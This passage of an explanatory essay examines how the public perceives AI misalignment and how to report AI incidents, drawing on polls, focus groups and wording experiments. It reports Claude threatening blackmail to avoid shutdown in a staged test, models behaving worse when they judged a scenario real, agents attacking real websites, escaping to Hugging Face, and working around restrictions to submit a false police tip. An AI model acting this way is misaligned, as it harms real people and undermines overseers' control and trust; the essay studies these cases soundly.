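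Anthropic's later explanation partly supports this reply. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced Claude's use of blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. Imitating such text involves no malice, but a model that imitates a fictional blackmailer can still send a real threat if it has access to an email account.

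Another result from 2025 counts against the sceptic. When Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more often when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was a test.

The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 affected real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

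Anthropic then altered a transcript from one incident to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway, so its belief that the exercise was a simulation can't fully explain the attack. However, this test covered only one incident, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

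Models have now misbehaved outside invented stories as well as in them. It is still somewhat reasonable to doubt how much people can learn about the assistant they use at work from a security exercise run without the safeguards of a released product. Cheating on a test is also far less serious than threatening humanity, and no incident so far can show how likely AI is to go from one to the other.

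### What experts and the public disagree about

Experts who argue about catastrophic risk mostly disagree about that gap. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

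On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about current facts and 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be impossible to recover from.

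One optimistic argument closely resembles the belief that AI has no motives. It holds that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm humanity because it was designed rather than evolved. This argument appeared in only 6 chains of reasoning, compared with 10 for the view that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Among the pessimistic chains, 14 relied on the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. So even if every optimist on the podcast accepted that AI can have goals, most of the disagreement would probably remain.

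Podcast guests are not typical of the public, and they may have reasons they didn't give on air. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August that year, found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. In their own words, people mainly cited inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation, rather than AI pursuing its own aims.

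CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026, after that year's incidents, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

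These answers are compatible, because someone can worry about both misalignment and misuse and still worry more about people misusing AI. They are also evidence against the idea that most of the public dismisses misalignment as impossible. People may see it as less urgent than misuse, which is easier to imagine because it involves a person doing harm.

People may also overestimate how much an AI must do to cause a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and the AI involved can be far less capable than a superintelligence. For example, if a hospital's scheduling agent meets its waiting-time target by deleting patients from the list, the hospital loses some control over who gets treated, even though the agent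 has not taken control of anything.

### Focus groups before and after a real incident

A real incident may persuade people who doubt forecasts. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious describes two rounds of focus groups it held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a script as they listen.

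The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect and that both liberals and conservatives then found future risks plausible.

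One possible reason is that people are less convinced by warnings from company leaders they don't trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people even suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* mentions a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind an open letter on slowing AI development. An incident that embarrassed OpenAI is harder to dismiss as advertising.

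Liberals may also have needed less persuading. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The account of the incident reminded participants of films and television series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *Star Trek*. Engagious acknowledges that the new script may have prompted these comparisons, since it mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. HAL, the computer in *2001* that speaks calmly while killing astronauts to protect its mission, is a better example of misalignment than the trucks in *Maximum Overdrive*, which simply turn murderous. Someone who pictures the trucks may go on thinking that a dangerous AI has to hate people.

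The account may also have made the incident sound more dramatic than it was. Engagious summarises it as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception". But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. He spoke a day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, before the company had published its full investigation. Still, participants may have reacted partly to the claim of deception, and not only to a model that broke rules to get a better score.

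The comparison between the rounds is weak evidence for other reasons too. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which participants received much better. Since participants in each round heard only one version, it's unclear how much of the change came from Hugging Face. Engagious sells this kind of research and had designed the script to build support for regulation, so it had an interest in finding a message that worked.

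Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, such as requiring AI companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. This result didn't depend on the incident. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them well. People can evidently support safety rules without believing that an AI can have goals of its own.

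### An audience at Harvard

A longer argument can also change minds, at least in the short term. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then answered questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that attendees took before and after the event.

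The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whom the researchers could match across both surveys, the average answer rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was.

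People who knew less about the topic beforehand changed their answers more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain why newcomers changed theirs more. Newcomers may have been hearing the arguments for the first time. The experts' figure represents only two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to one of the counterarguments, that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

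This audience was far from typical because people had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction, and 93% agreed before it began that reducing this risk should be a global priority. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question about the probability of such an outcome. The audience survey was anonymous, but attendees may still have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people who analysed the responses. There was no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

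The survey also didn't include a question about whether AI could have goals. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they stopped believing that a machine has no motives. Others may have already believed that AI could have goals, and raised their estimates because they now expected it to become powerful sooner.

### Malfunction, negligence or an AI with aims

When an incident becomes public, people hear competing descriptions of it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

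In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model came across a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as if it might have information (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

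Anthropic mostly described the behaviour as a technical fault, using phrases such as "unintended" actions and "minimal real-world impact". But it also called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. That goes beyond an ordinary malfunction, because a machine that is merely broken doesn't look for another way to do its job.

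The Philadelphia police mainly blamed Anthropic for the false homicide tip that Claude submitted. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards. It also objected to an AI presenting invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. Both complaints would stand even if Claude had no motive.

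Some journalists chose words that suggest a motive. Moon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that the agents had "meddled" with the sites. Landymore compared the model to "an unscrupulous prankster". A prankster wants to fool someone for fun, whereas Claude seems to have been completing a task that Anthropic had instructed it to set itself. Readers who find the idea of a mischievous computer silly might reject the whole story along with the comparison.

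Reactions to the Hugging Face incident were similarly divided. Willison (2026) called it an accident in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blamed weak security and told Booth that the test environment had never been truly sealed off. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called it a "crime" that OpenAI should have had a legal duty to disclose, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests AI models for scheming, saw it as a warning about losing control of more powerful systems.

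These descriptions can all be true of the same incident. A company can train a model in a way that rewards cheating, put it in an environment with a security flaw, and fail to notice for days that the model has gotten out. But people who accept only one of the descriptions will look for only one remedy. Someone who sees a malfunction may want the configuration fixed, and someone who sees negligence may want inspections and fines. Only people who also accept that the model was pursuing a score have a reason to ask whether its training should change, as Anthropic said it was doing with Claude's training.

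People who believe that AI has no motives can easily blame a malfunction or a careless company. They could therefore favour strict rules but be too confident that better security would solve the problem. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company tries to patch each escape route, but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

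## What experiments suggest for communicating AI safety

A journalist can write that an AI model "decided to escape" from a test, or that it exploited a security flaw and reached the internet. Critics of AI coverage often object that the first version is anthropomorphic, meaning it describes software as if it were a person, and they worry that this misleads readers about what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions.

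### Human-like and neutral wording

The researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific between January and May 2026. They analysed the answers of 815 people who got at least seven of nine reading comprehension questions right. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

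Hou and colleagues edited each set of articles into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other, neutral version referred only to the mechanisms behind them. The neutral version also presented AI as a tool that people use. For example, a recommendation system that influences shoppers became one that companies use to influence shoppers. A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles warning about the dangers of AI.

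Participants answered questions on 13 outcomes before and after reading. The table shows the average change for three of them, on five-point scales.

| Text | Humans may lose control of AI | Safety testing is effective | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, neutral wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
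| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warning about AI | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor = P(results, if wording has no effect) / P(results, if wording has an effect)

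To calculate the bottom half of this fraction, the researchers described the effect sizes they expected with a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. They counted a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence that wording has no effect, and one above 10 as strong evidence. They treated anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

For the two technologies combined, the Bayes factor for loss of control was 7.1, meaning the results were about seven times as likely if wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the expected kind. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally probable should now be 88% confident that wording has no effect. The Bayes factor was above 3 for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm and whether safety testing works, and it was inconclusive for the other.

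The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which matter most for alignment, with a Bayes factor of only 1.9 for loss of control. Combining the technologies also hid a difference between them. Human-like wording left readers slightly more worried about losing control of language models but slightly less worried about losing control of recommendation systems, though both effects were small enough to be due to chance.

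The result also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. For language models, seven outcomes gave moderate evidence of no effect. If Hou and colleagues had expected effects half as large, only two of the seven would have stayed above 3, the threshold for moderate evidence. The study is therefore good evidence that human-like wording doesn't have a large immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

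The warning had clearer effects. Its readers became less confident in safety testing and less positive about AI's effect on society, so a single reading session can change opinions. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the questions changed. Before reading, they covered mild claims, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they covered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warning. These people ended up about 0.2 points more worried than expected based on readers of the language model articles, so the warning probably increased their concern about losing control.

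One session can't show what happens when people read for years that AI "thinks", "wants" and "lies". Hou and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter if it reaches millions of people. The edited articles were also neutral explanations of technology that didn't accuse any AI system of deceiving anyone. Readers may care more about the choice of verb when it is part of an accusation.

### Presenting chatbots as companions

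*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by contrast, found that how researchers presented AI changed what people believed about it. In November 2024, they showed US adults one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. All three had the same narrator and the same explanation of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

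The 470 participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings for thinking and remembering (5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups) and for emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. A second experiment with 604 people in August 2025 produced the same pattern. But the machine and tool videos didn't lower ratings below those of people who had watched no video.

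The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of articles but kept their content, whereas the companion video made a new claim about what language models are. The studies also measured different things, and a person could come to believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing her mind about who should pay when it gives a customer wrong information. If Hou and colleagues had asked about mental capacities, they might have found an effect too.

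People who had watched no video probably already thought of AI as a machine, which may be why the machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings. Those people rated AI's emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale, so these ratings could hardly fall further. This doesn't explain why ratings of its thinking, which were near the middle, also stayed the same. People may have seen no conflict between being a machine and being able to reason, just as many participants in earlier studies described AI as a reasoning machine without feelings.

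Telling people that AI is "just a tool" to stop them from imagining that it has a mind could also have the unwanted effect of encouraging them to trust its answers. People who had watched the tool video trusted language models' output more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31 out of 7).

### Which topics make people willing to act

Campaigners must also choose which risks to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six topics. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and participants chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

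Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method gives a clear ranking because people must choose a best and a worst message and can't rate them all highly. But it doesn't show how well any message works, because one topic would come last even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act. Three messages are also too few to represent a topic. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People chose the topic's other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

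Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Participants may instead not have believed the claim, or not have seen how a petition would prevent extinction.

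Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The researchers measured how willing participants were to act and scored each topic on an index. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38. The scores only compare topics, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes little effort.

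In both studies, extinction motivated people less than more familiar harms did, but the most motivating harm differed. Environmental harm wasn't among the topics in the American study, and jobs ranked far from the top in the British one. The list of topics, the country and the quality of each message could all affect the ranking.

Both teams want to help people campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue that the public must be mobilised to demand AI regulation. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use immediately. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it offered its research to a future AI safety movement. These aims explain why both teams asked what makes people act rather than what helps them understand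 AI, but they don't make the results wrong. Social Change Lab had planned to test extinction among other harms without knowing which would be most effective.

### Willingness to act and accurate understanding

A message can make people willing to act without teaching them anything true. Suppose one leaflet says that AI will take most jobs within a year, and another explains that economists disagree about how many jobs it will replace. The first might get more people to sign a petition but leave its readers worse informed. The two studies that ranked topics would not detect this, because they didn't measure what people learned.

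*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about AI harm increased their concern, but stories with an identifiable victim increased it more than stories with statistics. Participants also rated the stories about victims as more vivid, and a mediation analysis linked that vividness to their greater concern.

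Greater concern is an improvement only if people were less concerned than the evidence warrants. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using stories of real harm, whether or not such harm is common, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A reader who hears about one teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may greatly overestimate how often this happens, unless the story also gives a rate or says that nobody knows it. A campaigner may still consider the story fair because the harm did happen.

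A study could ask people how willing they are to act and then test whether they understood the risk. For misalignment, it could ask whether an AI needs feelings to pursue a goal, whether its developers chose that goal, and whether the incident took place in a test. Hou and colleagues used comprehension questions only to exclude people who hadn't read the articles carefully.

It would also help for experiments to include some false warnings. Suppose people believe 50% of true reports of AI misbehaviour and 10% of false ones. One message raises these figures to 80% and 12%, while a different message raises them to 85% and 60%. If researchers measured only belief in true reports, the second message would seem slightly better, even though it mostly made people more gullible.

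### Support for an off switch

Engagious's focus groups suggested that people can support safety measures without accepting any theory about AI's mind. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%) agreed at similar rates.

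A person could want an off switch because she thinks AI might pursue its own goals, because criminals might take it over, or because dangerous factory machines have one. If 42% of these voters also believed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, as in the survey by Eom and colleagues, at least 28% would believe this and still want an off switch. This is only a rough illustration because the surveys covered somewhat different populations.

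The 86% probably overstates how firm this support is. The question asked people to agree or disagree, and people tend to agree with a pollster's statements. It also didn't mention any downsides or how the switch would work. Shutting down a system that hospitals and banks depend on would be harder than shutting down one chatbot, and could itself do serious damage.

When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between two policies, they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. These questions are better because they offer an alternative, but the institute's description of the standards included preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, which few people would vote against.

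The institute's questions about data centres show how much support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. A ban on local data centres had 57% support when the other choice was to allow them without AI rules, and 38% when the other choice included safety requirements and help for workers. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure, but either one alone gives an incomplete picture of public opinion.

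### Advice and the evidence for it

The table grades five pieces of advice for people who write about AI misbehaviour by how directly experiments have tested each one. "Tested" means a randomised experiment has compared messages with and without the recommended feature. "Indirectly supported" means related experiments suggest the feature may help.

| Advice | Grade |
|---|---|
| Describe behaviour before motive | Tested for wording only, with little effect on opinions |
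| Explain how training produced the behaviour | Indirectly supported |
| Name the people responsible | Indirectly supported, with mixed results |
| Compare the system with people doing the same task | Indirectly supported |
| State the test conditions | Untested |

The main reason to describe behaviour first is accuracy. An investigator can check in the records that an agent copied an answer, but not that it "wanted to cheat", and some readers may reject the whole report because of the word "wanted". Hou and colleagues' results suggest that writers don't lose much by choosing neutral verbs, but they don't show that neutral verbs make a report of misalignment more convincing.

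An explanation of training can show how a system came to pursue something that nobody intended. The second video experiment offers indirect evidence that explaining how AI works may make people more alert to its faults. Participants answered factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious chatbot that sometimes contradicted itself, as when it said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that diving there was completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants. However, noticing a contradiction is much easier than recognising misalignment. Jago and Laurin studied the effect of telling people that algorithms learn from human decisions, but their subject was discrimination.

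Naming people gives readers someone to hold responsible even if they think a machine can't be blamed. Bigman and colleagues found that people were angrier about a biased algorithm when they learned it came from a sexist company. But Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that presenting recommendation systems as tools used by companies didn't change how responsible readers thought developers were for AI harms. Participants judged responsibility in unrelated cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. A report may need to name a specific decision, such as a company leaving a test computer connected to the internet.

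A human baseline matters because people compare AI with whoever would otherwise do the job. In the experiments by Pethig and Kroenung, women were more interested in being evaluated by an algorithm if the alternative was a man. If a medical chatbot misses 4 in every 100 serious illnesses, a patient also needs to know how many her doctor would miss. The comparison should also include the scale of the harm, because a fault in a popular chatbot may affect millions of people at once, while one doctor's bad habit affects one practice.

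Reports of AI incidents should state the test conditions, because a threat to a fictional person and a threat to a real one are different events. No experiment covered here has tested whether this helps readers judge the incidents more accurately. The conditions should probably come early. Many participants in an experiment by Greussing and colleagues couldn't recall a notice about a chatbot's data sources, so readers may easily miss a caveat near the end.

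### Rewriting a headline

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test was part of the warning that Hou and colleagues gave their participants. A newspaper might report it like this:

> Terrified AI blackmails boss to save its own life

This invented headline claims that the AI felt fear and was alive, and it implies that the boss was real. A better headline and opening would be:

> **Claude threatened blackmail in a staged test by its maker**
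>
> Anthropic's researchers gave the AI model Claude access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to shut Claude down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic later traced Claude's behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil, and says that its newer models no longer do this.

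The new version describes the threat without making claims about what Claude felt. It names Anthropic as the designer of both the model and the test, and states that the test was staged. It also explains where the behaviour came from, attributing the explanation to Anthropic because it is the company's own account.

The experiment has no human baseline because it tested only AI models. Writers shouldn't fill that gap by guessing how many employees would blackmail their boss. Researchers could ask people to play the same role, but the comparison would be imperfect because participants would know that nobody would be hurt.

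The word "staged" might lead some readers to dismiss the result. The article could address this by adding that Claude misbehaved more often when it concluded that a scenario was real. To be accurate, it should also say that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use at the time.

Nobody has tested this pair of headlines. Researchers could show each headline to a random half of readers and ask them what Claude did, whether the executive existed, and whether the result gives any reason to worry about real systems. The new headline would be better if more readers understood what happened, even if fewer were alarmed.

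### Arguments against this advice

Repeatedly correcting the belief that AI is objective might teach people to distrust everything AI produces. Someone who rejects a chatbot's correct medical information because she has read about AI blackmail is no better informed than someone who believes everything it says. The video experiments are somewhat reassuring, because the machine video reduced reliance on contradictory answers but not reliance overall, and its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who had watched no video. But that video explained how AI works, and a series of reports about bias and deception might have a different effect.

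The warning used by Hou and colleagues is more concerning because it made people less confident in safety testing. They might have concluded that companies need to test more carefully, or that testing is pointless. The study didn't measure which, and the difference matters to anyone who wants the public to support mandatory tests. A warning could make the second conclusion less likely by explaining what a test can detect and what it can miss.

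Mechanical language can also mislead. Hou and colleagues sometimes replaced "the model performs a task" with "the model is used to perform a task". This works well for a company that uses software to recommend films, but it would be false for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The incident was important because nobody was using the agents to do that, and describing them as tools may hide this by implying a human user.

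Calling such behaviour a "malfunction" or an "unexpected output" has the same fault, because readers can't predict what the agent might do next unless they know it was working towards a result. Words such as "searched", "tried" and "worked around" convey this without implying fear or malice. Even a chess program is hard to describe accurately without any verbs of this kind, though critics of anthropomorphic language might object to them.

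A campaign designed to persuade can give an inaccurate picture of AI risk even when every sentence in it is true. A campaigner who follows the topic rankings might talk only about jobs, children and the environment, because misalignment is harder to explain and less likely to produce signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that such a campaign can still reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also apply to more dangerous systems.

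They acknowledge that it could also end with age limits on chatbots, which would do little about an agent that cheats in its training. People who had supported the campaign might then think the problem was solved. To avoid this, campaigners would have to explain at some point why a system can pass a safety test and still pursue the wrong goal. No experiment has yet shown how to explain that well.
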